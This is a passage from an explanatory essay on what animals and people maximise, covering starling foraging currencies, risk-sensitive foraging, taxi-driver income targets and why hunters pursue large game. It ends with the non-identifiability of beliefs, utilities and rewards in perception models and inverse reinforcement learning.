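None of the currencies explained why the birds spent much of the available time resting. An animal maximising energy per day should keep foraging until it runs out of time or can't digest any more. The researchers suggest that foraging may be more dangerous than resting, while walking and flying are about equally dangerous. Danger would then affect how long a bird forages but not whether it walks or flies. An earlier starling experiment by Bautista and colleagues (1998), in *Optimal Foraging and Beyond*, had the same difficulty. Net rate fitted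 the birds' foraging only when the researchers left out the time spent resting.

Wild birds show a similar preference for rate when they have no time to rest. *Test of theory of foraging mode* reports that goldcrests, tiny woodland birds, forage without a break all day in winter. They hover for food when it is abundant and use methods that take less energy when it is scarce. Maximising net rate can explain this change. If every gain in the earlier table fell by half, the low-effort option would break even and the high-effort one would lose half a joule per minute, so low effort would now give the higher net rate. Low effort would be more efficient in both cases.

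### Hunger and the risk of starvation

All these currencies are averages, but a small bird in winter can die because of one bad day. Risk-sensitive foraging theory takes this into account. Suppose a bird needs to collect an amount $R$ before dusk to survive the night, and the total it collects follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Its chance of surviving is

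$$P(\text{survive})=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu-R}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ gives the proportion of a standard normal distribution that lies below a value.

Suppose a steady food source and a variable one both provide 10 kilojoules on average, with standard deviations of 1 and 4. A bird that needs 8 kilojoules to survive has a 98% chance with the steady source and a 69% chance with the variable one. A hungrier bird that needs 12 has a 2% chance with the steady source and a 31% chance with the variable one. The hungrier bird should choose the variable source even if it provides only 9 kilojoules on average, because the bird's chance of surviving would still be 23%. So hunger can change which source is best, even to one with a lower average intake.

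The classic evidence comes from yellow-eyed juncos, a small songbird. In 1980 the ecologist Thomas Caraco and colleagues reported that the birds tended to choose a fixed number of seeds when they were collecting enough energy for the day, and a variable number when they weren't. Later attempts to find the same switch in other animals have had mixed results.

Animals also prefer some variable rewards for reasons unrelated to starvation. Bateson and Kacelnik describe an experiment in which starlings chose between five units of food after a fixed 20 seconds and the same amount after either 2.5 or 60.5 seconds, with equal probability. The birds strongly preferred the variable delay, although it averages 31.5 seconds and so provides less food over time. A bird in danger of starving might gamble like this, but several other theories predict the same preference.

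To narrow down the explanation, Bateson and Kacelnik adjusted the fixed delay until six starlings were indifferent. If the birds cared about long-run intake, this should have happened at 31.5 seconds. But suppose they work out the rate for each delay separately and then average the two. The equivalent fixed delay $d$ is then given by

$$\frac{1}{d}=\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{2.5}+\frac{1}{60.5}\right),$$

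which makes it 4.8 seconds. The starlings' average was 5.6. Such a rule explains the preference for variable delays without any reference to hunger, and the birds could eat as much as they liked every afternoon, so an unlucky morning hardly put them in danger.

The rule doesn't explain the juncos' behaviour, because averaging rates gives a different value from the long-run rate only when the delay varies, not when only the amount does. A preference for variable food therefore supports the starvation theory only if it changes in the predicted direction when the animal gets hungrier.

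Hunger can also make consistent preferences look inconsistent. Starlings can seem to change their preference between two options when a third, inferior one becomes available. *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* attributes this to the birds' energy state. If the extra option changes how much a bird has eaten, it also changes the value of its next meal.

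### Does each failed story just lead to another?

When net rate failed to predict honeybees' loads, biologists proposed that bees maximise efficiency instead. They suggested that starlings rest because of predators, since no energy currency could explain it. Gould and Lewontin (1979) object to this way of reasoning in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*. They argue that biologists break an organism into separate traits, tell a story about how natural selection perfected each one, and replace any story that fails with another of the same kind, rarely considering that a trait might have no adaptive purpose.

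The paper's title refers to the spandrels of St Mark's in Venice, the tapering spaces that form wherever a dome rests on arches. These spaces are a by-product of the arches, though their mosaics fit so well that the architect might seem to have designed the spaces for them. An animal's behaviour could likewise be a by-product of how its body or brain develops. Critics of Bayesian models of the mind make a similar complaint.

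Many biologists who use optimality models reply that they take it as a working assumption that natural selection produces optimal animals, and aren't trying to prove it. They use the models to test more specific assumptions, such as which currency an animal maximises, what it can do and what limits it. *Optimality Modeling in a Suboptimal World* (2008) also argues that optimality models are useful whether or not the strong claims about natural selection are true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes adaptationism as a view about nature from adaptationism as a way of doing science, and in this reply, biologists defend only the second.

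The reply works only if a test can show the specific assumptions to be wrong. The starling experiment with 11 amounts of required flight meets this condition, because gross rate and efficiency failed to predict the birds' choices. Hodges's test with three amounts of nectar doesn't meet it, at least for the choice between net rate and efficiency. *Optimality models & the test of adaptationism* (Orzack and Sober, 1994) sets out what a real test of a trait's optimality would require, and few studies met that standard.

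The reply is harder to defend for starlings that appear to choose irrationally. In *Irrational choice and the value of information*, Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik (2015) let the birds choose between two keys. One gave food on 20% of trials and immediately showed a colour that indicated whether food was coming. The other gave food on 50% of trials, but its colours didn't indicate the outcome. Either way, the bird had to wait 10 seconds for the outcome and could do nothing to change it. The six birds in the analysis chose the informative key 99.9% of the time, and so missed 60% of the food they could have had.

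Vasconcelos and colleagues explain this with a predator that chases prey. If the predator sees that the prey will escape, it gives up and looks for something else, so in nature it would never have to wait for a reward that it knows isn't coming. Natural selection would then have had no reason to make birds count such waiting as a cost. If $p$ is the chance of food and $t$ the length of the wait, a bird that ignores useless waiting and the time between trials values the keys at

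$$\text{informative}:\ \frac{p_{\text{info}}}{p_{\text{info}}\,t}=\frac{1}{t},\qquad \text{uninformative}:\ \frac{p_{\text{other}}}{t}.$$

The informative key is worth more however rarely it gives food, as long as the uninformative one doesn't always give food.

This explanation led to new predictions, although it looks like the sort of rescue that Gould and Lewontin criticise. If useless waiting is the cause, birds should lose their preference for the informative key when the information arrives only at the end of the 10 seconds. In a second experiment that tested this, birds almost always chose the 50% key. A rival explanation was that the rare colour signalling guaranteed food was an especially pleasant surprise. When the researchers removed that colour for another group, the birds still came to prefer the informative key after a few sessions.

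The explanation predicted the birds' behaviour less well when the researchers made food rarer. The birds kept their preference when the informative key gave food on 15% and then 10% of trials. At 5%, their average preference fell to about 75% and was no longer statistically distinguishable from chance, although the formula predicts no change until the probability reaches zero.

The evolutionary argument also has a gap. Vasconcelos and colleagues write that the birds' preferences would maximise gains if the birds could use the information, but a real predator that gives up a chase also has to find new prey. If searching takes $S$ seconds, the informative option yields $0.2/(S+2)$ rewards per second and the 50% option yields $0.5/(S+10)$. The informative option is therefore better only if the search takes less than about 3.3 seconds. In the experiment, 25 seconds passed between trials. If a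 search took that long, a bird should choose the 50% option even if it could abandon every hopeless chase.

To explain the preference, the researchers therefore also have to assume that birds ignore search time when they compare options. They argue that this follows from how animals learn, since search time is the same for both options and so does not affect how an animal compares their relative values. That may well be correct, but it makes part of the preference a by-product of a learning mechanism, the kind of explanation that Gould and Lewontin wanted biologists to consider.

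The experiments give good evidence about which waiting times starlings count, but they don't test why starlings evolved to count them that way. A simple liking for early information would also disappear when the information comes late. Comparing species could help separate these explanations. If the preference evolved because predators can abandon a chase, it should be weaker in animals whose ancestors could rarely give up early.

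## What do people maximise outside the laboratory?

Researchers studying starlings could set how much flying each meal required, and they found that the birds maximise their net rate of energy gain. Nobody has that kind of control over people who hike, drive taxis or hunt. Researchers have measured all three activities in detail, but they still have to infer what people want from them and believe about their situation.

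### Walking over rough ground

Muller, Bonnen and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of foothold selection during locomotion using terrain reconstruction*, studied nine people walking over large rocks. Two of them walked in a dry creek bed in Texas and seven on a trail in California. Each wore an eye tracker with a camera that filmed the ground ahead, and a suit with 17 motion sensors. Because the camera moved with the head, it filmed each rock from several angles, and software used these views to reconstruct the shape of the ground. The researchers matched the head's position in the suit's data to the camera's position in the reconstruction, so that they could plot every glance and footstep together on the reconstructed ground. Reconstructions of the creek bed from separate walks typically differed by about 4 centimetres at the footholds.

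The walkers looked mostly at the ground two or three steps ahead, and no further than about five. In *Binocular vision and the control of foot placement during walking*, the study that produced the California recordings, people looked at nearer footholds when they had less visual information about depth.

To find out which paths people prefer, Muller and colleagues divided each walk into runs of five steps and used a computer to generate routes with random footholds from the same starting points. These routes avoided ground too steep to stand on and included no step longer or steeper than any that walker had taken. All nine walkers chose flatter steps than those in the random routes, with a typical slope of 9.5 degrees compared with 14.9. People therefore take height into account, but a random route is easy to beat, and the comparison doesn't measure how close they came to the best route.

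The researchers then compared each run with straighter routes between the same two points. Where the straighter routes were steeper, people's own paths wound more. To see what such a detour reveals, suppose that a walker minimises the distance walked plus $k$ times the total height climbed and descended. A straight route is 3 metres long with 0.6 metres of height change, and a detour is 3.3 metres long with 0.3 metres of height change. The detour is better if

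$$3.3+0.3k<3+0.6k,$$

which means that $k$ must be greater than 1. But a walker with a $k$ of 0.8 who overestimates every height by half would also take the detour. Even if we knew that the walker judged heights correctly, $k$ would combine the energy used in stepping up with the danger of falling, and the path alone doesn't separate them.

The link between steepness and winding was stronger in people with shorter legs, with a correlation of −0.83 across the nine walkers. Rothkopf and Hayhoe take this as a sign that people have remarkably good estimates of how demanding each route is for their own body. That seems too strong, because nobody measured those demands. The sample is also very small, a common problem in studies of natural walking according to *Gaze and gait dynamics are shaped by terrain type during urban walking* (2026). All four women had shorter legs than all five men, so weight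 or strength could explain the result. Each walker's link is also a correlation, so it measures how consistently their detours followed the slope, not how far they would walk to avoid a given climb.

People's choices also varied a lot. The relationship was strong when the researchers averaged many runs of similar steepness, but much weaker for individual runs. Muller and colleagues suggest that walkers rely on learned rules of thumb about which paths are preferable.

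Runners seem to solve the problem differently. *How human runners regulate footsteps on uneven terrain* reports that runners did not aim for flatter spots, although this should have made them more stable. They kept the forward and backward forces of each step small, which limited how much an uneven landing could unbalance them. The researchers suggest that this frees the eyes for tasks such as planning a route around large obstacles. A preference for flat footholds may therefore be specific to walking, which allows more time to choose each step.

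Researchers largely agree on the physical task. The main unknown is the utility function, meaning how people weigh energy, stability and time. Researchers also don't know how uncertain walkers are about the ground, or how far ahead they plan. A biomechanical model suggests planning eight or nine steps ahead on simpler ground, but the walkers rarely looked more than five steps ahead. They may have picked up information about more distant steps through peripheral vision.

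### When should a taxi driver go home?

A New York taxi driver who rents a cab for a shift keeps the fares and can stop whenever they like. In *Labor Supply of New York City Cabdrivers*, Camerer, Babcock and colleagues (1997) found that drivers tended to work shorter days when they earned more per hour. The wage elasticity of hours, which is the percentage change in hours worked for each 1% rise in hourly earnings, was clearly negative in two of the three samples and about −1 for inexperienced drivers.

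Camerer and colleagues proposed that drivers aim for a certain income each day and go home when they reach it. If the target is $T$ and hourly earnings are $W$, the driver works $T/W$ hours, so the elasticity of hours with respect to hourly earnings is −1. Working to a daily target is an inefficient way to earn money. Someone with a target of \$240 works 12 hours on a day that pays \$20 an hour and 8 hours on a day that pays \$30, for a total of \$480. Working 8 hours on the first day and 12 on the second would bring in \$520.

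Errors in the recorded hours can produce the same pattern, a problem economists call division bias. The researchers calculated hourly earnings by dividing a day's income by the hours worked. Suppose a driver always works 10 hours and earns \$250, but the records sometimes show 8 hours and sometimes 12. Hourly earnings then appear to be \$31.25 on the "short" days and \$20.83 on the "long" ones, and the elasticity is again −1, although the driver has no income target.

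Camerer and colleagues knew about the problem, so they also estimated each day's hourly earnings from what other drivers made. The elasticity stayed negative in the two larger samples, but they had few drivers to compare on any one day. Something that affects everyone's earnings may also affect how much people want to work. On the evening before a holiday, for example, fares may be plentiful while drivers want to get home.

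Farber (2014), in *Why You Can't Find a Taxi in the Rain*, got a different answer from a much larger dataset, electronic records of every trip in about 5 million shifts by 8,802 New York drivers. Calculating hourly earnings as each driver's income divided by hours gave an elasticity of hours worked of −0.10. Estimating hourly earnings from other drivers on the same day gave +0.59, so drivers worked about 6% longer when hourly earnings were 10% higher.

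The title refers to a popular use of the target theory, which is to claim that taxis disappear in the rain because drivers reach their targets early. Farber found that cabs were busier in the rain, with passengers aboard for about 5% more of the time. But traffic was slower, so hourly earnings hardly changed and drivers could not have reached a target any sooner. There were still about 7% fewer taxis on the road. Farber's explanation is that driving in the rain is unpleasant, which gives drivers a reason to work less that doesn't appear in the fare records.

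### What does the driver expect?

A target need not control every decision. In Farber's version of the theory, a driver who earns $Y$ in $h$ hours has a utility of

$$U=(1\pm\alpha)(Y-T)-\frac{\theta}{1+\nu}h^{1+\nu},$$

with a plus sign while income is below the target and a minus sign above it. The second term is the cost of working, which grows faster as the day gets longer. If $\alpha$ is 0, the target has no effect. If it is positive, each dollar is worth more before the driver reaches the target than after.

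Suppose a driver expects to earn \$25 an hour and would work 10 hours at that rate, which gives a target of \$250. The table shows how long this driver should work when the actual rate is unexpected, with $\alpha = 0.2$, $\nu = 2$ and $\theta = 0.25$.

| Actual hourly earnings | Best hours without a target | Best hours with a \$250 target |
|---|---|---|
| \$20 | 8.9 | 9.8 |
| \$24 | 9.8 | 10.4 |
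| \$26 | 10.2 | 9.6 |
| \$30 | 11.0 | 9.8 |

A driver with no income target works longer whenever the pay is better. If the driver has a target of \$250, he or she stops at exactly that amount when the hourly rate is \$24 or \$26, and so works fewer hours on the better-paid day. At \$20 the driver stops before reaching the target, and at \$30 the driver keeps working past it.

The economists Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin proposed that people's targets are the incomes they expect. If so, a target can shorten the day only when earnings are unexpectedly good. If the driver had expected \$30 all along, the best choice would be 11 hours, as it is without a target. Farber estimates that only about an eighth of the variation in hourly earnings is unexpected, since most of it follows the time of day and the day of the week.

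This limits how much a target could explain, but it also provides a test. With the values in the table, the target should determine the driver's hours when earnings are between about 6% below and 8% above what the driver expected. (Farber gives wider limits, which match a driver whose hours respond more strongly to pay.) Average earnings were within 7% of the prediction on about nine days in ten, so the elasticity should usually have been close to −1. The actual elasticity was +0.38 even on the half of days when earnings were closest to the prediction.

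The test assumes that drivers expect what Farber's statistical model predicts. A different assumption about expectations had already reversed one conclusion. In *Is Tomorrow Another Day?* (2005), Farber examined drivers' decisions to stop or continue after each trip and concluded that hours worked mattered much more than income. Farber (2008), in *Reference-Dependent Preferences and Labor Supply*, then estimated each driver's income target from the same decisions. The targets seemed to matter little, because they varied so much from day to day and drivers so often stopped before reaching them.

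In *New York City Cab Drivers' Labor Supply Revisited*, Crawford and Meng (2011) reanalysed these data with targets based on each driver's past averages for the same day of the week. They also assumed that drivers have a target for hours and experience working beyond it as a loss. The decision to stop depended mainly on hours when a driver's early earnings were higher than usual, and mainly on income when they were lower. This reversal is hard to explain without targets, because an unusually good morning makes little difference to a driver's lifetime wealth.

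Researchers also disagreed about the task. In the 1997 data, a good morning tended to predict a good afternoon, so a driver who then went home early gave up better-paid hours. Farber found almost no such relationship in the 2005 data. In that case, a driver without a target should pay almost no attention to how the morning went. The dispute is therefore about both the structure of the task and the driver's utility, and the driver's expectations connect the two.

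### Targets that move during the day

A target may also change within a shift. Thakral and Tô (2021), in *Daily Labor Supply and Adaptive Reference Points*, analysed nearly all New York taxi trips from 2013. After 8.5 hours of work, a driver who had earned 10% more than usual was about 3% more likely to stop. If the extra money had all come in the last hour, the driver was about 10% more likely to stop, but extra money from the first four hours had little or no effect.

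Thakral and Tô explain this with a target that gradually adjusts to surprises. They estimate that it adjusts by about 40% of a surprise within an hour and 90% within four. A driver who unexpectedly earned \$50 would feel about \$30 ahead after an hour, but only \$5 ahead after four. This could explain why studies that tested for a fixed daily target found such weak effects.

*Taxi Drivers' Response to Cancellations and No-Shows* examines a setback closer to pure bad luck, using evidence from Singapore. After a passenger cancelled or failed to appear, drivers worked longer and earned more per hour, partly by taking shorter breaks. The effect on when they stopped was strongest when their income was near the average for a shift, and insignificant when it was much lower or higher. The formula above predicts this pattern because the value of another dollar changes only at the target. The effect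 also faded quickly after the first hour, as expected if the target adjusts.

Two experiments tested whether people in other jobs work towards an income target. In one, described in *Towards an Understanding of Reference-Dependent Labour Supply*, Andersen, Brandon and colleagues (2025) had a stranger pay some Indian market vendors 500 rupees, about a week's earnings, for a pack of betel nuts that usually cost 17. Vendors with a fixed daily target should have stopped work, but those who were overpaid went home no earlier than others and haggled just as hard. Because the overpayment came in the morning, vendors with a moving target could have raised it by the time they decided when to leave, but vendors who never had a target would also have kept working.

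*Labor Supply among Homeless Street-Paper Sellers* (Ekman, Jakobsson and Kotsadam, 2026) reports an experiment with 109 people who sell a magazine in Stockholm, most of them homeless or in insecure housing. Sellers normally keep 40 kronor per copy. A coin toss decided which sellers received an extra 10 kronor for each copy sold by mobile payment during one monthly issue. A seller aiming for a fixed income would have sold up to 20% fewer copies with the bonus, but those who received it sold about 21% more.

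A second analysis of the same people is the most useful part of this study for the taxi dispute. When Ekman and colleagues applied the method of the early taxi studies to sales from before the experiment, they found a strongly negative elasticity, which would have suggested income targets. They attribute much of this result to division bias. The survey answers were similarly misleading. About half of the sellers who responded said they had an earnings target, but only 7 of these 32 said they would stop if they reached it early.

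The size of the bonus effect is uncertain, because without the most active seller it falls by half and is no longer statistically significant. The sellers also knew about the bonus in advance, so if people's targets are the incomes they expect, the bonus would have raised their targets too, and they should have sold more. The experiment is therefore evidence only against fixed targets. A fixed daily income no longer looks like a good description of what most drivers or sellers want. There is considerably better evidence that recent surprises affect when drivers stop.

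### Why do men hunt large animals?

A taxi driver's earnings belong to the driver, but a hunter may give away most of his catch. Among the Hadza of Tanzania, men who hunt large animals succeed only about 4% of the time, and when they do, people from other households come to take meat. Hunting large animals therefore looks like a poor choice if the aim is to feed one's own family.

Kristen Hawkes and other anthropologists therefore proposed in the 1990s that men hunt large animals partly to show off. A big kill attracts a large audience, and it reliably signals the hunter's qualities because it is hard to fake. He may gain sexual partners, or other people's deference, even if his family eats little of the meat. This explanation fits the same facts about food but differs on what the hunter is maximising.

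An important early argument was that Ache men in Paraguay could get more energy by extracting starch from palms than by hunting. In *Why Do Men Hunt?*, Gurven and Hill (2009) say the estimate for palm starch was wrong because a laboratory had misjudged how much of the palm fibre was edible and nobody had counted the time needed to find a suitable tree. Only about one palm in 35 has usable starch.

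With the corrected figures, palms yield about 1,050 kilocalories per hour and hunting yields about 830 from meat alone. Men also collect fruit, honey and larvae on hunting trips, which brings their total to about 1,340. Whether hunting yields more than palms therefore depends on whether we count only the meat or everything a man brings back. Gurven and Hill conclude only that the two ways of foraging provide comparable amounts of energy.

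For the Hadza, large animals gave the highest published returns even without such additions. Men obtained about 1,500 kilocalories per hour from them, compared with at most 1,170 from small game, while women obtained about 900 from roots and berries. These averages include many unsuccessful days and count all the meat, including what other families eat.

Sharing makes the unsuccessful days easier to survive. If each hunter has a 4% chance of a kill per day, a man who hunts only for his own household has a 75% chance of getting nothing in a week. If ten such men hunt independently and share, the chance that none of them makes a kill that week is about 6%. The average amount of meat per household is the same, but long gaps without meat are much rarer.

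This insurance doesn't by itself explain why any particular man hunts. If his neighbours would feed him anyway, he could gather roots and eat their meat too. The insurance gives him a reason to hunt only if the meat he receives later depends on what he gives now. In a model of sequential decisions, the transition function would describe that dependence.

Gurven and Hill argue that what people receive usually depends on what they give. They estimate that giving meat and fish earned Hiwi families in Venezuela a return of about 35 to 45% of what they gave, apart from the effects of kinship and of living nearby. They also reanalysed Hadza data and found that hunters gave more to those who gave to them. Ache men who don't hunt are generally not invited on later treks. However, on Ache forest treks, the amount of meat one family gave another was unrelated to the amount it got back from that family.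 If there is an exchange there, it may be between each man and the whole band.

Hunters also keep some control over the meat. For the largest animals, a Hadza hunter's family received about 30 kilograms per kill, compared with 13.5 for other families. Meat provides protein and fat, which are often scarcer than the carbohydrates in plants, so an hour's hunting may be worth more to a family than the energy in the meat suggests.

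The table combines these points for an imaginary household that keeps 20% of the meat and later gets back 40% of what it gives away. In the last row, a kilocalorie from meat is worth 1.25 times as much as one from roots.

| What the calculation includes | Hunting, value per hour | Gathering, value per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Only food the household keeps | 300 | 900 |
| Meat that other families later return | 780 | 900 |
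| Extra nutritional value of meat | 975 | 900 |

The man should gather according to the first two rows and hunt according to the third. The comparison also favours gathering by assuming that the household keeps everything it gathers, whereas Ache and Hiwi women give away about 55% of what they collect. The dispute is therefore about both task structure (whether gifts bring returns) and utility (how much nutrition and status are worth).

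Even if hunting can feed a family, men may not hunt for that reason alone. In *Family Provisioning Is Not the Only Reason Men Hunt*, Hawkes, O'Connell and Coxworth replied that Gurven and Hill had themselves accepted that mating and status often motivate men, the change Hawkes had proposed almost twenty years earlier. The two sides are closer than their titles suggest, and they now differ mostly over how much weight each motive has.

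A successful hunt is weak evidence about those weights, because the same animal can feed a man's children and impress his neighbours. Cases where the two goals favour different prey are the most informative. Small game is one such case, since families mostly keep it, and even Hadza men hunt it when they get the chance. Among the Meriam of the Torres Strait, by contrast, women collect shellfish and small fish while men pursue larger fish and bring in less food per hour. Differences in nutrients don't explain the men's choice. Gurven and Hill accept that these men get less food than they could, and call for research into how common this is.

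## Can beliefs and utilities be recovered from behaviour?

The ambiguity about why men hunt also appears in a much simpler problem, the choice between fleeing and staying. Suppose one forager thinks a predator is nearby one time in ten, and that staying near a predator does 4 times as much harm as staying does good when there is none. Another thinks a predator is nearby only one time in 46, but that the harm is 20 times the benefit. These two foragers make the same choice after every possible signal.

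To see why, let $p$ be the prior probability of a predator and $k$ the ratio of cost to gain. A forager should flee when the signal's likelihood ratio is above $(1-p)/(pk)$, and

$$\frac{1-1/10}{(1/10)\times 4}=\frac{9}{4}=\frac{45}{20}=\frac{1-1/46}{(1/46)\times 20}.$$

The prior and the cost ratio affect behaviour only through this threshold. A researcher who watched either forager for a lifetime could measure the threshold of 2.25 very precisely, but any cost ratio $k$ would still produce it when paired with the prior $p=1/(1+2.25k)$. A ratio of 100, for example, would require a prior of 1/226. No amount of such data could single out one of these combinations, a problem known as non-identifiability.

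The complete class theorem, from statistical decision theory, shows how general the problem is. In its standard form, the theorem states that when payoffs are known and there are finitely many states, any Pareto-optimal policy is optimal for some prior. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy does better in one state without doing worse in another.

Even when the payoffs are known, some behaviour is not optimal under any prior. Suppose a forager hears a rustle 40% of the time when a predator is there and 20% of the time when none is. Staying yields −100 if there is a predator and 5 if there isn't, and fleeing yields 0. A forager that stays when it hears a rustle and flees when all is quiet gets an average of −40 with a predator and 1 without. Tossing a coin between always fleeing and fleeing only from a rustle gives −30 and 2, which is better in both cases, so no prior can justify the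 forager's policy. But a researcher who can also choose the payoffs can justify it, because it is optimal for an animal that gains 100 from meeting a predator, loses 5 by feeding in peace, and thinks that predators are there 4% of the time.

*Observing the Observer (I)*, a paper on inferring what people believe from what they decide, gives a broader form of the theorem, in which some pair of prior and loss function always makes the observed decisions optimal. Behaviour alone therefore can't show that an agent isn't Bayesian. The paper adds that researchers can still test whether a rival model, such as a minimax rule, explains the same data better than a Bayesian one.

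### What perceptual experiments can identify

The same trade-off applies when an observer has to estimate a quantity such as a duration or a speed. Acerbi, Ma and Vijayakumar (2014), in *A Framework for Testing Identifiability of Bayesian Models of Perception*, start from the observer's best estimate after a noisy measurement $x$, which is

$$\hat s^*(x)=\arg\min_{\hat s}\sum_s P(s)\,P(x\mid s)\,L(\hat s,s),$$

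where $L$ is the loss. Now multiply the prior by some function $\phi_1(s)$, the likelihood by $\phi_2(s)$ and the loss by $\phi_3(s)$. If the product $\phi_1\phi_2\phi_3$ is the same in every state, the best estimate doesn't change. The two foragers are an example, since one has prior odds five times as low and a cost ratio five times as high.

Experimenters reduce this freedom by making assumptions about the observer's noise and goals, or by measuring one of the quantities separately. Acerbi and colleagues worked out whether such assumptions are enough. They specified an imaginary observer and calculated which other observers would give nearly the same responses in an experiment of a given size.

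In one simulated experiment, an observer saw intervals of roughly half a second to just over a second and reproduced each one. With 500 trials for the shorter intervals and 500 for the longer ones, the analysis recovered the observer's priors poorly and usually made them too narrow. Imprecise timing and imprecise movements both scatter the responses, so an analyst can mistake one for the other. This also affects the estimated prior, because the responses are pulled towards its middle by an amount that depends on the ratio of the timing noise to the prior's width. An analyst who thinks the timing noise is 8% instead of 10% therefore has to make the prior a fifth narrower to explain the same pull.

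Measuring the movement noise in a separate experiment removed most of the error. This design had a 79% chance of recovering the prior more accurately than any of three alternatives, one of which used the same range of intervals for all 1,000 trials. A prior favouring slow speeds was easier to recover, using judgements of moving patterns at high and low contrast. If people have such a prior, experiments of this kind should therefore detect it, but the calculation isn't evidence that people have one.

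Straub, Niehues and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse decision-making using neural amortized Bayesian actors*, look at people who throw or slide something towards a target and stop short. They may think that targets are closer than they are, or they may be saving effort. Imagine two players, Anna and Ben, whose errors in judging distance grow in proportion to the distance. Anna expects targets to be about 2 metres away and doesn't mind effort. Ben expects them to be about 4 metres away but shortens every slide by 13%. If both give a weight of 0.8 to what they see and 0.2 to their prior on a logarithmic scale, then for a perceived distance $m$ they slide the puck

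$$\text{Anna: } m^{0.8}\times 2^{0.2},\qquad \text{Ben: } 0.87\times m^{0.8}\times 4^{0.2}.$$

These are equal at every distance, because $0.87\times 4^{0.2}$ and $2^{0.2}$ are both about 1.15. Testing more distances therefore won't tell the players apart, but blurring the target will. If the blur doubles their perceptual noise, both players should weight what they see and their prior equally. With a target 4 metres away, Anna's average slide then drops from about 3.5 metres to 2.8, while Ben's stays at about 3.5.

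Straub and colleagues tested this idea on simulated players. With 45 trials at each of two noise levels, they could estimate both the prior and the cost of effort well. With 90 trials at a single level, the estimates were less certain, and an error in one tended to come with an error in the other.

Hahn, Wang and Wei (2026), in *Identifiability of Bayesian models of perception*, prove a much more general result. They assume small noise and a loss that is a power of the error, $|e|^{\alpha}$, but the prior and the observer's precision can have almost any smooth shape. With one noise level, an experiment can reveal how precisely the observer perceives each value, but it can't separate the prior from the exponent. An observer with prior $P_1$ and exponent $\alpha_1$ responds in the same way as one with exponent $\alpha_2$ and prior

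$$P_2(s)\propto P_1(s)\,J(s)^{(\alpha_2-\alpha_1)/4},$$

where $J$, the Fisher information, is the inverse square of the perceptual noise at each value. Suppose an observer perceives near-vertical lines twice as precisely as oblique ones, so that $J$ is four times as large there. A flat prior with squared error then produces the same responses as a prior twice as high near vertical with the fourth power of the error.

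An experimenter who tests two noise levels can in principle recover the prior, the precision and the exponent for almost every model, even without knowing how noisy each condition is. In simulations by Hahn and colleagues, using four noise levels instead of one seemed to improve recovery more than doubling the number of trials did.

"Almost every" leaves out a model that researchers often use for durations and other magnitudes. In this model, errors grow in proportion to the quantity, a pattern called Weber's law, and the prior is normal on a logarithmic scale. Let $x$ be the observer's reading on that scale, $w$ its weight, and $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0$ the prior's mean and standard deviation. The best estimate is

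$$w\,x+(1-w)\left(\mu_0+c\,\sigma_0^2\right),$$

with $c$ equal to 0 for absolute error and 1/2 for squared error. Changing the noise changes $w$, but the prior mean and the loss function always appear in the same sum. If $\sigma_0$ is 0.5, someone with a prior centred on 800 milliseconds who minimises absolute error responds exactly like someone with a prior centred on 706 milliseconds who minimises squared error. Anna and Ben don't have this problem, because effort shortens Ben's slides by the same proportion at every noise level. Hahn and colleagues suggest training people on a distribution with two peaks instead. In a simulation, this made the loss function identifiable.

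### Many rewards fit the same policy

Inverse reinforcement learning is the task of estimating an agent's reward function from its policy for making a sequence of decisions. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell recognised in 2000 that many reward functions can make the same policy optimal. The simplest is a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that no single experiment can therefore rule out the possibility that an agent wants nothing. No method is guaranteed to recognise such an agent either, because it might happen to behave exactly like an agent with a goal.

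Some rewards that explain the same behaviour are harder to dismiss than the zero reward. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) gives a general way to construct them, which works for a bee who returns to the hive after every visit to flowers. If her discount factor is 0.9, we can add 9 to the reward for each visit to flowers and subtract 10 from the reward for each return. Since $9-0.9\times10=0$, the changes cancel over every trip, and the best policy stays the same. We can't tell from the bee's route whether she likes flowers and hates the hive or is indifferent to both places and only wants nectar.

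Watching the bee somewhere else can help. If she could visit a second patch of flowers before going home, the extra 9 would give her a reason to stay out longer. Amin and Singh proved that an observer who sees optimal behaviour in a wide enough range of environments can work out the reward function, apart from its zero point and scale, which don't affect any choice. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) studies a related approach, in which several experts share a reward function but face different circumstances. These experts usually favour better actions but don't always choose the best one, so how often they choose each action also shows how much better one is than another.

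### Preferences or mistakes?

All these results assume that the agent chooses well, at least on average. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops that assumption. It describes an agent by a reward function $R$ and a "planner" $p$, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes any biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy, $p(R)$. For example, each of the following explanations fits the forager that stays in a patch for 7.5 minutes, although 5.7 minutes would bring in the most food.

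| What the forager wants | How it chooses |
|---|---|
| As much food as possible | plans well but misjudges the journey |
| Nothing | stays 7.5 minutes, whatever it wants |
| To stay exactly 7.5 minutes | picks what it wants most |
| Not to stay exactly 7.5 minutes | picks what it wants least |
| As little food as possible | plans as if it wanted the opposite, and misjudges the journey |

Any reward function fits any policy, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces that policy. Watching the agent in more environments doesn't remove this ambiguity, since the agent might make mistakes in all of them.

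Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the usual scientific preference for simple explanations won't rule out the strange ones here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. Any explanation has to contain enough information to produce the behaviour, and adding "wants nothing" or "wants to do exactly this" makes the program only slightly longer. The sensible explanation needs more information, because it must also specify which parts of the behaviour are mistakes. Reversing both the reward and the planner takes little more than two minus signs, so the explanation in which a forager wants to starve is about as simple as the one in which it wants to eat.

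This isn't a complete proof, because program length depends on the programming language, as it did for AIXI's prior, and one could design a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue only that no reasonable language would have this property, which raises the same problem of defining "reasonable". Still, the argument about the minus signs is hard to avoid, because almost any practical language can express them briefly.

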